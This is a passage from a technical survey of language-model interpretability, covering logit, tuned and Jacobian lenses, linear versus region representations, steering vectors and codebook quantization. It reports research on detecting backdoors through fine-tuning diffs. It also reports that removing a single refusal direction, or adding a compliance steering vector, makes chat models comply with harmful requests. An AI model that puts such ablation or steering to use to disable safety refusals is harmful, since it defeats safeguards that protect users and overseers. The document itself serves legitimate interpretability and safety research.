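The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. It works fairly well on GPT-2, where its predictions get closer to the model's final answer from one layer to the next. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it often fails on other models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read, rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also biased towards some tokens, whatever the text. Its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other, differ by 0.0068 bits.

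One cause is that layers may store a concept along different directions. Suppose a middle layer stores "cat" along (0, 1), and later layers rotate it to (1, 0), where the unembedding expects it. The activation (0, 3) then contains a strong "cat" signal, but the logit lens gives "cat" a score of zero. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a correction, first applies an affine map:

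logits = W · norm(Ah + b)

They trained a separate A and b for each layer to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, a learned lens of this kind raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8 percent to 30–36 percent. So when the logit lens fails, the concept may still be a direction, but a different one from the direction the last layer uses.

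### Disagreements between lenses

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which isn't always what the model is computing at the layer being read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers the tuned lens mostly shows very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly shows rarer ones. The paper describes the logit lens as untrustworthy there, but the tuned lens also needed checking, since its training could have produced the common tokens.

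Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They computed how a small change to an activation affects the last layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the resulting Jacobians over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, which replaces A. They found that on prompts requiring an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step, and they considered it less useful than even the logit lens for inspecting these steps.

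In one example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), researchers asked a model to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. But a forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

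The Jacobian lens is especially relevant to the debate about regions because a ReLU network's Jacobian changes from one linear region to the next. In the small network above, the average rate of change didn't match the rate in any of the four regions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout, though the two deviate when the activations aren't normally distributed.

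Plateaus show how large such a deviation could be. The two-neuron error correction from the previous section outputs 0 for any x up to 0.25 and 1 for any x from 0.75 upwards. If x is always either 0 or 1, the slope is zero at every activation that occurs. The averaged Jacobian is then also zero, and a lens built from it detects nothing, even though the line y = x fits both cases perfectly.

The J++-lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement of the Jacobian lens, sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. It then merges the eight matrices into one, with weights fitted to questions that have a known intermediate step. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used it to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They decoded the changes fine-tuning had made to a model's weights, and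 the J++-lens ranked the backdoor's target word higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 of 12 settings. The final lens is a single matrix, and the refinement also changes how the Jacobians are computed, so this result doesn't show that different clusters need different readouts.

### Every linear readout is also a partition

Consider a model with three tokens and two-dimensional activations. The word vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "dog" and (0, −1) for "fish", so an activation (x₁, x₂) gives them the scores x₁, −x₁ and −x₂. "Cat" beats "dog" where x₁ is positive, "cat" beats "fish" where x₁ + x₂ is positive, and "dog" beats "fish" where x₂ is greater than x₁. The boundaries meet at the origin and divide the plane into three wedges:

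```
       dog    |    cat
              |
              |
             / \
           /     \
         /  fish   \
```

With a larger vocabulary, token i wins where (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x is positive for every other token j. Each of these conditions keeps one side of a flat boundary, so the winning token's cell has flat sides and no dents. The cells form a power diagram, as the regions of a ReLU layer do. Normalisation usually makes no difference to the winner, because it divides all the scores by the same positive number. (In GPT-2 it also adds constants, so the cells there have flat sides only after normalisation.)

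At the last layer, directions and regions therefore give the same information, except about tokens that never have the highest score. The word vectors determine the cells, and in the example the three boundaries determine the word vectors, apart from a common scale and shift. A fourth token with the vector (0, −0.2) would have a direction along which its score rises but no cell, because its score would never be the highest.

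The example also shows how a linear readout can seem to depend on regions. Adding (0.5, 0) to an activation always raises the score of "cat" relative to "dog" by 1. This changes the top token from "dog" to "cat" if the activation starts at (−0.2, 1), but not if it starts at (−2, 1). Someone who recorded only the top token would conclude that the effect depends on where the activation starts.

A logit lens or tuned lens applied to a middle layer divides the activation space into cells of the same kind, but the remaining layers can map two activations from one cell to different answers.

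### Othello and the choice of feature

The linear probes of OthelloGPT described at the start classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" almost perfectly but did much worse at classifying them as black or white. The two pairs of labels are related by whose turn it is. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then c × t is +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

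Suppose the model stores this product, m, along one direction and t along another. Colour is then m × t, which a linear probe can't compute because its flat boundary can classify at most three of the four combinations of m and t correctly.

A single direction works well for "mine" and "yours" but poorly for colour. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a probe fitted only to those turns would read colour well, but it would give the wrong colour almost every time on white's turns. Colour therefore has opposite directions in these two parts of the data, as the region view predicts. Before anyone tried "mine" and "yours", the poor result for colour could have been mistaken for evidence of regions. Other apparent cases of region-dependent meaning may also disappear with a better choice of feature, though nothing guarantees that one always exists.

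### Theory for the last layer, experiments in the middle

The proofs of linear structure apply only to the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives several examples. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Probes for the location of places and the dates of events stopped improving about halfway through the network. Several of the nonlinear representations the survey lists come from the last layer, including a spiral that some models use for numbers in two-digit addition.

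Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. The training text matters as well as depth. They cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who looked for linear maps from the subject of a fact to its object. These maps worked for relations whose subject and object often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

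The logit lens tends to work poorly in the middle layers, even though probes succeed there. Both can be true because a trained probe can use any vector, while the logit lens can use only the word vectors.

### Storing a feature and reading it out

Garg and colleagues use "linear representation" for the claim that features add up as vectors, and "linear accessibility" for the separate claim that linear probes can recover the features' strengths.

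A feature can be stored along one vector and read with another. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). With strengths of 2 and 3, the activation is (3.8, 2.4). Using the "cat" vector as a probe gives 3.8 instead of 2, because the "happy" vector points partly in the same direction. The probe (1, −0.75) is at right angles to "happy" and gives 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, the correct strength. Each probe should be nearly at right angles to the vectors that store the other features. If the vectors are long enough, a probe can also be nearly at right angles to the vector that stores its own feature.

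Linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation. For a million features (m), with at most 100 present at once (k), the earlier formulas give about 138,000 dimensions for linear probes (k² log m) and 920 for a nonlinear decoder (k log(m/k)). The theorems leave out constant factors, so these figures show only how quickly the two requirements diverge. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a threshold or a ReLU to each probe doesn't help much.

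These requirements guarantee a correct reading for every combination of k features. In a typical combination, much of the interference cancels, which is why the estimate by Li and colleagues in the previous section was only about 0.16 for 100 features in 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe could therefore work on most inputs but fail on combinations where the interference adds up, even if every feature is a direction and no regions have meanings of their own.

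### Facts that the logit lens misses

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared a linear and a nonlinear readout at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The prompts came from five families and had single-token answers. The linear readout was the logit lens, which Billa counted as correct if the right answer had the highest score. For the nonlinear readout, Billa trained a small network to adjust the activation before the unembedding.

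| Family | Example | Model's own accuracy | Logit lens, best layer | Nonlinear readout, best layer | Layer where nonlinear readout passes 50% | Layer where logit lens passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, … | 78% | 71% | 95% | 1 | 19 |
| Geography | Paris is the capital of … | 60% | 28% | 100% | 7 | 22 |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = … | 66% | 69% | 90% | 11 | 21 |
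| Word transform | The opposite of hot is … | 62% | 51% | 65% | 19 | 18 |
| Analogy | hot is to cold as big is to … | 72% | 45% | 63% | 20 | 17 |

At layer 15, the logit lens scored zero on all five families. Billa writes that the nonlinear readout scored above 70 percent on all five at that layer, but Billa's tables show that it never scored that high on word transforms or analogies, so the claim can hold only for sequences, geography and arithmetic. On word transforms and analogies, the logit lens passed its threshold first, though that threshold was lower.

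The comparison doesn't establish Billa's conclusion that the model stores the missing answers nonlinearly, because the word vectors are fixed while the nonlinear readout could adapt to each family. At its best layer, the nonlinear readout got every geography answer right, although the model itself was right only 60 percent of the time. The readout must have learned something about which answers Billa wanted, and perhaps some of the answers too.

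A fairer comparison would be with a linear map trained on the same prompts. Billa trained a tuned lens on general web text instead. It made the answers readable two to five layers earlier, but much of the gap remained. Billa also reports a linear probe that was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but it apparently only had to separate prompts with one chosen answer from all others. For sequences, 423 of the 433 prompts did not have that answer, so a probe that always guessed "no" would have been right 98 percent of the time. Whether some other linear readout could find these facts at layer 15 is still unknown.

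### From readable to used

Even a perfect readout can't show that the model uses the information, so Billa also tested steering vectors. Across 24 pairs of concepts, steering worked best for concepts that the logit lens could read well at some layer (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models).

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found 10 of 72 combinations of task and model in which adding a vector produced correct answers even though the logit lens rarely had the right answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps, but it could only rescale and shift the entries of an activation, not rotate it. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, and none of Nadaf's readouts found it in the other five.

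The two studies used different kinds of vector, which may explain the disagreement. Billa's vectors came from prompts with different answers, so each pointed towards a particular word. Nadaf compared prompts that contained worked examples with prompts that didn't, so those vectors probably carried an instruction, such as "give the opposite". If only later layers apply that instruction, the earlier layers would contain no answer to read.

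There is also direct evidence that models use some of the directions that lenses read. Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influence the tuned lens from the model's activations. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" components of the activation, its answer changed to "Rugby".

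They then extracted a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part made of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it for another concept's moved that concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent of trials, even though they had rescaled both changes to the same size.

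This is good evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, since it identifies particular directions and shows that the model uses them. A successful readout without such an intervention is much weaker evidence, because regions can produce one too. Both results provide little evidence either way about the strong form. The few directions that the Jacobian lens finds active at a time never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, and the rest could have a different structure.

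## Steering a model by adding a vector

Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside an activation is tailored to what the activation already contains. Steering is cruder, because researchers add the same vector to every activation, whatever is in it. Even when the model's behaviour then changes as they intended, the vector may not be the direction along which the model represents that behaviour.

### Making and applying the vector

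The standard method is contrastive activation addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Researchers start with hundreds of pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer at the end. In a dataset about impatience, for example, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the impatient answer, and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researchers record the residual stream at that letter in a chosen layer and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

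s = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

They then add a multiple of s at the same layer, at every position after the prompt:

new x = x + a × s

The number a is the steering strength, and a negative a discourages the behaviour. An earlier method used the difference from a single pair, but averaging over many pairs cancels out much of what is specific to each pair. The layer also matters. Billa found that vectors for facts worked only in the late layers of Gemma-2-2B and had no effect in the middle layers, where the logit lens couldn't recover the facts either.

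### The refusal direction

In the best-known success, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed one difference-of-means vector for each of several chat models. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. When the researchers instead removed each activation's component along the vector, at every layer and position, models that had refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful instructions complied far more often. Together, these results are good evidence that the models use the direction.

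Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the direction for a request being harmful is separate from the direction for refusing it, so a model tricked into complying may still represent the request as harmful.

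In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet steering with any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The vectors differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details.

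A shared direction could explain this. If each vector were an even mixture of one common refusal direction and one direction of its own, with all these directions at right angles to each other, every pair of vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Joad and colleagues found a core of sparse autoencoder directions common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to particular kinds. But some pairs of vectors were nearly at right angles, so those pairs can't share much of a common direction. Refusal rates were close to their maximum at the reported strengths, which would hide differences between the vectors' effects.

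Removing a direction revealed more than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety-related direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of prompts in categories unrelated to safety. The single refusal direction reported in 2024 was therefore real, but it accounted for only some refusals.

### How a linear effect can look like a switch

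A steered model often changes its behaviour suddenly. This can happen without the activation crossing a border, because the softmax can make an evenly changing score look like a jump. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and at steering strength a the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no") are z = −4 + 2a. The probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Strength a | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
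|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the middle steps change the probability almost four times as much as those at the ends. If the model always gives its more probable answer, the answer changes only at a = 2.

The starting point also matters, as it did for "cat" and "dog" in the previous section. If the log-odds for a question start at −8, a strength of 3 still adds 6, but this raises them only to −2, so the answer stays "no".

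### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, tested a model of this kind. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, half of which fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples answered as the persona would answer, and they steered towards the persona with 33 different strengths. Their formula adds the two influences:

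log-odds of the persona's answer = b + c × a + g × Nᵖ

Here b is the starting level, a is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants c and g set how much steering and examples count, and p is below 1, so each further example adds less than the last. With invented values that give −4 + 2a + √N, the answer switches at 16 examples without steering, at 4 with a strength of 1, and at 36 with a strength of −1.

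Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants for each persona using some steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. For the number of examples at which the answer switches, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The probabilities were equally predictable in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed fewer examples.

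These results support a constant effect on the log-odds, because the same vector shifted the curve by a predictable amount whether the prompt contained few examples or many. They are weaker evidence about individual questions, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random sets of examples and questions, and note that their formula fits averages better than raw data. The average would rise smoothly even if each question switched abruptly, provided they switched at different steering strengths.

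A correlation between probabilities is also insensitive to changes in log-odds at the extremes. Log-odds of 4 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998, so the log-odds could level off there without lowering the correlation much.

The formula held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer fell back towards 0.5, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

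### Why steering is unreliable

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, released more widely in 2026, Braun (2025) asked why some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each, then tested them on 500 other prompts and measured the score of the answer showing the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it on about a third of prompts, and that share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour.

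Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. The other was the distance between the two groups along the vector, relative to the spread within each group. Both also predicted how many prompts moved the wrong way.

Braun's length measurements show roughly how weakly the pairs' differences aligned. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions, so if the lengths don't depend on the angles, these ratios imply average cosines with the averaged vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, then, a typical pair's difference pointed about 60 degrees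 away from the averaged vector.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the analysis to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. The correlation remained strong when the paper controlled for the layer or the dataset.

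Some of this correlation comes from how steerability was measured. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined it as the change in the answer scores per unit of strength, and one unit adds the whole vector, so a longer vector has a larger effect. In the persona datasets, the full ratio still predicted steerability better than length alone in most models. Length is also less likely to explain Braun's finding about prompts that move the wrong way, since lengthening a vector doesn't reverse a linear effect.

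Braun concluded that the hard behaviours have nonlinear representations, which no single vector approximates well. That would fit the region view, but Bhattarai and Alhanai's other experiment suggests a different explanation. They built two groups of artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, one of which differed between the groups, and tried to recover that direction by subtracting one group's mean from the other's. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well they recovered it. A low ratio may therefore simply mean that the vector is a poor estimate of a real direction.

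More data probably wouldn't have fixed Braun's vectors. For most behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one from all 500. But a stable vector can still contain something unwanted. Suppose a vector for impatience raises the score of the impatient answer by 1 and also raises the score of letter A by 2. The impatient answer's lead then grows by 3 when it is A and shrinks by 1 when it is B. If it is B in half the prompts, the vector moves those prompts the wrong way, although both of its parts are ordinary directions. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the variation between prompts to a bias of this kind, and regards it as one instance of the wider disagreement between pairs.

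Braun also found that other linear classifiers could completely separate the two groups, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the behaviours were linearly readable, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups of points when there are more dimensions than points.

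### Different vectors with the same effect

If several different vectors steer a model equally well, their success doesn't show that any one of them is the model's own direction. Braun made vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no vector type was consistently better than the others, and they tended to succeed on the same behaviours. On individual prompts, however, some vectors tended to succeed where others failed.

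*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Ready-made vectors for critical personas reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector made for the purpose. On a Gemma model, the persona vectors clearly outperformed random vectors once the steering was strong enough.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why this happens. For small changes, adding s changes the model's output scores by J × s, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. If a vector n satisfies J × n = 0, then s and s + n have the same effect. However, J changes from prompt to prompt, so s and s + n are fully interchangeable only if J × n = 0 on every prompt.

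It isn't clear that language models have many such vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that about 94 percent of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B make no difference to the output, because the activations from 200 prompts varied mainly along about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model. They also acknowledged that they hadn't checked whether the dimensions along which activations vary little are the ones that don't affect later layers.

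In their main experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as politeness, and then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The random vectors barely changed the scores that classifiers gave the text for each trait. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and anything below 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible.

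The models' next-token scores, however, changed a lot. Adding a vector of the same length as the steering vector, at right angles to it, changed the scores 54 to 84 percent as much as steering did in Llama, and 85 to 105 percent as much in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. But replacement removes one vector and adds another, which moves the activation about √2 times as far as addition does. If only length mattered, addition would have about 71 percent of the effect of replacement, and in Qwen it had 67 to 73 percent. Showing that the vectors have the same effect on the trait classifiers is a much weaker result than showing that they have the same effect on the model.

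This weaker result is compatible with the direction view. Suppose the later layers read politeness as the first entry of a two-dimensional activation. The vectors (2, 5) and (2, −3) both raise it by 2, although their cosine similarity is −0.57. Similarly, in Venkatesh and Kurapath's most striking case, two vectors for sentiment in Llama, made by different methods, had a cosine similarity of −0.54 and led to nearly the same classifier scores. The scores would also be close if neither vector had much effect, and the effect sizes for this test don't rule that out because they compare the vectors only with each other. Steering can show that a vector affects a behaviour, but other evidence is needed to show that the model stores the behaviour along that vector.

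### What would tell directions from regions

The region view also predicts that steering will often work. Adding the difference between two groups' mean activations to every activation in one group moves that group's mean exactly onto the other's. If the two groups lie in regions with different meanings, the model should start to behave as it does in the second region. Steering towards a cluster mean, which a later section covers, is explicitly based on this effect.

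The views differ more when researchers add the vector to activations elsewhere in the space. Suppose activations without a behaviour are centred on (0, 0) and those with it on (4, 2), so the steering vector is (4, 2). A third group, on an unrelated topic, is centred on (0, 6), and steering moves it to (4, 8), where there may be no real activations. If the behaviour is a direction, steering should change it by the same amount as before, but there is no reason to expect this if the vector's meaning depends on the region.

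What matters here is how much the behaviour changes, not the behaviour that results. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same step leaves different prompts at different end points. Braun measured the change and found that even its sign varied. This contradicts the simplest direction view, which assumes one clean vector and a linear readout, though an impure vector could still explain the result. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) falls between the region and direction views, proposing that each input has its own axis and that a vector's effect depends on its angle to that axis.

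Steering at small strengths also helps test the two views. On the direction view, the log-odds should begin to change at once and in proportion to the strength. On the region view, if the activation starts on a plateau, the log-odds should hardly change until the activation nears the region's border. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards five kinds of moral concern, and for each one a straight line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the response. This favours the direction view, but averages over many prompts can hide jumps, so the clearest test would plot the log-odds for one prompt at a time.

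If features are directions, adding two vectors should produce both effects. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tried this with vectors for the output language, for conciseness and for complying with requests the model would normally refuse. The combinations worked reliably when each vector was applied at a suitable layer and strength and the vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. The combinations became less reliable as the vectors overlapped more.

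Simple geometry predicts such failures. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between concise and expert. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the first two moves the activation 1.46 units along each, so both effects are too strong. Adding the second two moves it only 0.55 units along each. The region view can explain successful combinations only if the regions are laid out so that the step from English to French is the same for long answers as for short ones, and such a layout is most of what the direction view claims.

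Very strong steering seems like a good test of whether a model represents a trait as a region or a direction, because only a region has an end. Behaviour does break down in practice. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model with 35 billion parameters towards five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew as steering got stronger, then collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, while strong steering led to a new and stable kind of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's normal behaviour.

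A steering effect can rise and then fall even without a border between regions. Suppose three words have scores of 0, 2a and 4a − 6 at strength a. The second word's probability rises from 0.50 at a = 0 to 0.91 at a = 1.5, then falls to 0.02 at a = 5 as the third word becomes the most likely, although every score is linear in a. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a related pattern, in which words unrelated to the target begin to lose probability while target words are still gaining it.

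Layer normalisation may explain the collapse that Bigelow and colleagues found. When the added vector is much longer than the original activation, the normalised sum points in nearly the same direction for every question. The model may then answer every question the same way. It would match the persona half the time, because the persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions.

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a steering strength of 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two group means. For some personas, the effect kept its predicted shape up to a strength of 3, well past the activations that defined the target. If the target is a region, it must therefore extend far in the direction of the steering vector.

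## Networks retrained with vector quantization

A steering vector can have any strength because activations vary continuously. Some researchers have removed that continuity with vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a finite list called a codebook. As noted earlier, this should damage a network less if the region view is right than if the direction view is.

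### Four codes in two dimensions

*Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) gives the standard rule, which replaces a vector x with the code c in the codebook that minimizes ‖x − c‖².

| Code | Squared distance from (1.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.65 |
| (2, 0) | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) | 5.45 |
| (2, 2) | 3.05 |

The activation becomes (2, 0), which leaves an error of length 0.5. The points (1.1, 0.9) and (5, −3) also become (2, 0), because the cell for this code contains every point with x₁ above 1 and x₂ below 1.

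In spline theory, the gates of a ReLU layer also count as a kind of quantizer because they sort inputs into cells. But the layer still passes on information about where an input lies within its cell. Vector quantization discards that information, so a network that replaces each activation vector with a single code fits the strictest form of the region view.

### Codebooks inside a transformer

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to trained transformers and then trained them further. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head got its own codebook. Other versions had codebooks on the feed-forward blocks, or on both. Each codebook changes the output a of a head or block before it joins the residual stream:

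1. Compute the cosine similarity between a and every code, usually 10,000 of them.
2. Keep the k codes with the highest similarity.
3. Pass on the sum of those k codes instead of a.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling the vector a doesn't change its similarity to any code. A choice of eight codes out of 10,000 carries 91 bits, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can carry 16,384 bits.

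Choosing codes makes training difficult because a tiny change to the activation a usually doesn't change which codes are chosen, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes the backward pass as if the codebook had passed a on unchanged. Among the codes, only the chosen ones receive gradients. Tamkin and colleagues trained the whole network to predict the next token, and added a penalty for the distance between the sum of the chosen codes and the activation it replaces. Without this penalty, the codes often grew until training became unstable.

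### A machine with known states

To check what the codes represent, the researchers needed data whose hidden structure they knew. They used a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states. It had 100 states and could move from each one to any of ten others with equal probability. They wrote each state as two digits and trained four-layer transformers to predict the next digit.

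Without codebooks, 96.8 percent of the moves a network generated were valid. With codebooks on the attention heads only, and one code per head, 96.4 percent were valid. Adding codebooks to the feed-forward blocks reduced this to 63.7 percent with one code at a time. It rose to 76.3 percent with 4 codes, 91.5 percent with 16 and 95.8 percent with 128, though some of these versions also had longer codebooks. The network could therefore work without continuous outputs, but it had to add many codes together to generate valid moves almost as often as before.

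Tamkin and colleagues then studied the version in which both kinds of block use one code at a time. Some feed-forward codes were active only on the second digit of a particular state, while others identified a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations, far more than the layer's 128 neurons. The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons. But the direction view doesn't predict that single neurons have single meanings, so a linear probe for each state would have been a better comparison.

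When the researchers replaced the feed-forward codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing the code in just one layer, or only the attention codes, had much less effect. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and these states tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. These codes therefore represented the next digit more than the state itself, and the same may be true of the plateaus described earlier.

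This test suits codebooks unusually well because the machine is in exactly one state at a time, so a single codebook entry can describe it completely. A sentence, by contrast, can be in French, polite and about football at once.

### Changing the topic of a text

Quantization also reduced accuracy only modestly on natural language. Without codebooks, a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token correctly 50.5 percent of the time. With eight codes per attention head it scored 46.7 percent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, and with 64 codes it scored 48.4 percent. With codebooks on the feed-forward blocks instead, it scored 42.5 percent using 100 codes. The researchers raised this to 48.5 percent by splitting each vector into 16 pieces with separate codebooks. None of these versions was fully discrete,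 because the blocks without codebooks still added ordinary vectors to the residual stream.

To change what the model wrote about, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a text and picked by hand those that seemed to follow a topic. They activated these codes at every token, replacing either one or all eight of the codes in each head that had a code for the topic.

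| Topic | Texts mentioning it, unsteered | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, replacing one code per head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5 to 65 percent and of fire from 2.5 to 100 percent. The measure was crude, since any text containing "game" counted as being about video games, but the changes are large enough to show that the codes influence the topic.

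These results don't show that the model represents topics as regions. Replacing all eight codes with copies of one topic code makes the head's output eight times that code. This amounts to applying a steering vector at strength eight, except that it also removes whatever else the head would have contributed. More copies had a larger effect, as the direction view predicts.

### Retrained and frozen networks

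Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that retraining gives them a new network to interpret instead of the original. They also trained codebooks with the original network frozen, which is more informative about ordinary networks.

| Codebooks on attention heads | State machine (valid moves) | Children's stories (next token) | Wikipedia (next token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 96.8% | 59.3% | 50.5% |
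| Network and codes trained | 96.4% | 57.9% | 46.2% |
| Only codes trained, on the task | 58.5% | 47.1% | 31.2% |
| Only codes trained, to reconstruct activations | 43.4% | 51.7% | 28.4% |

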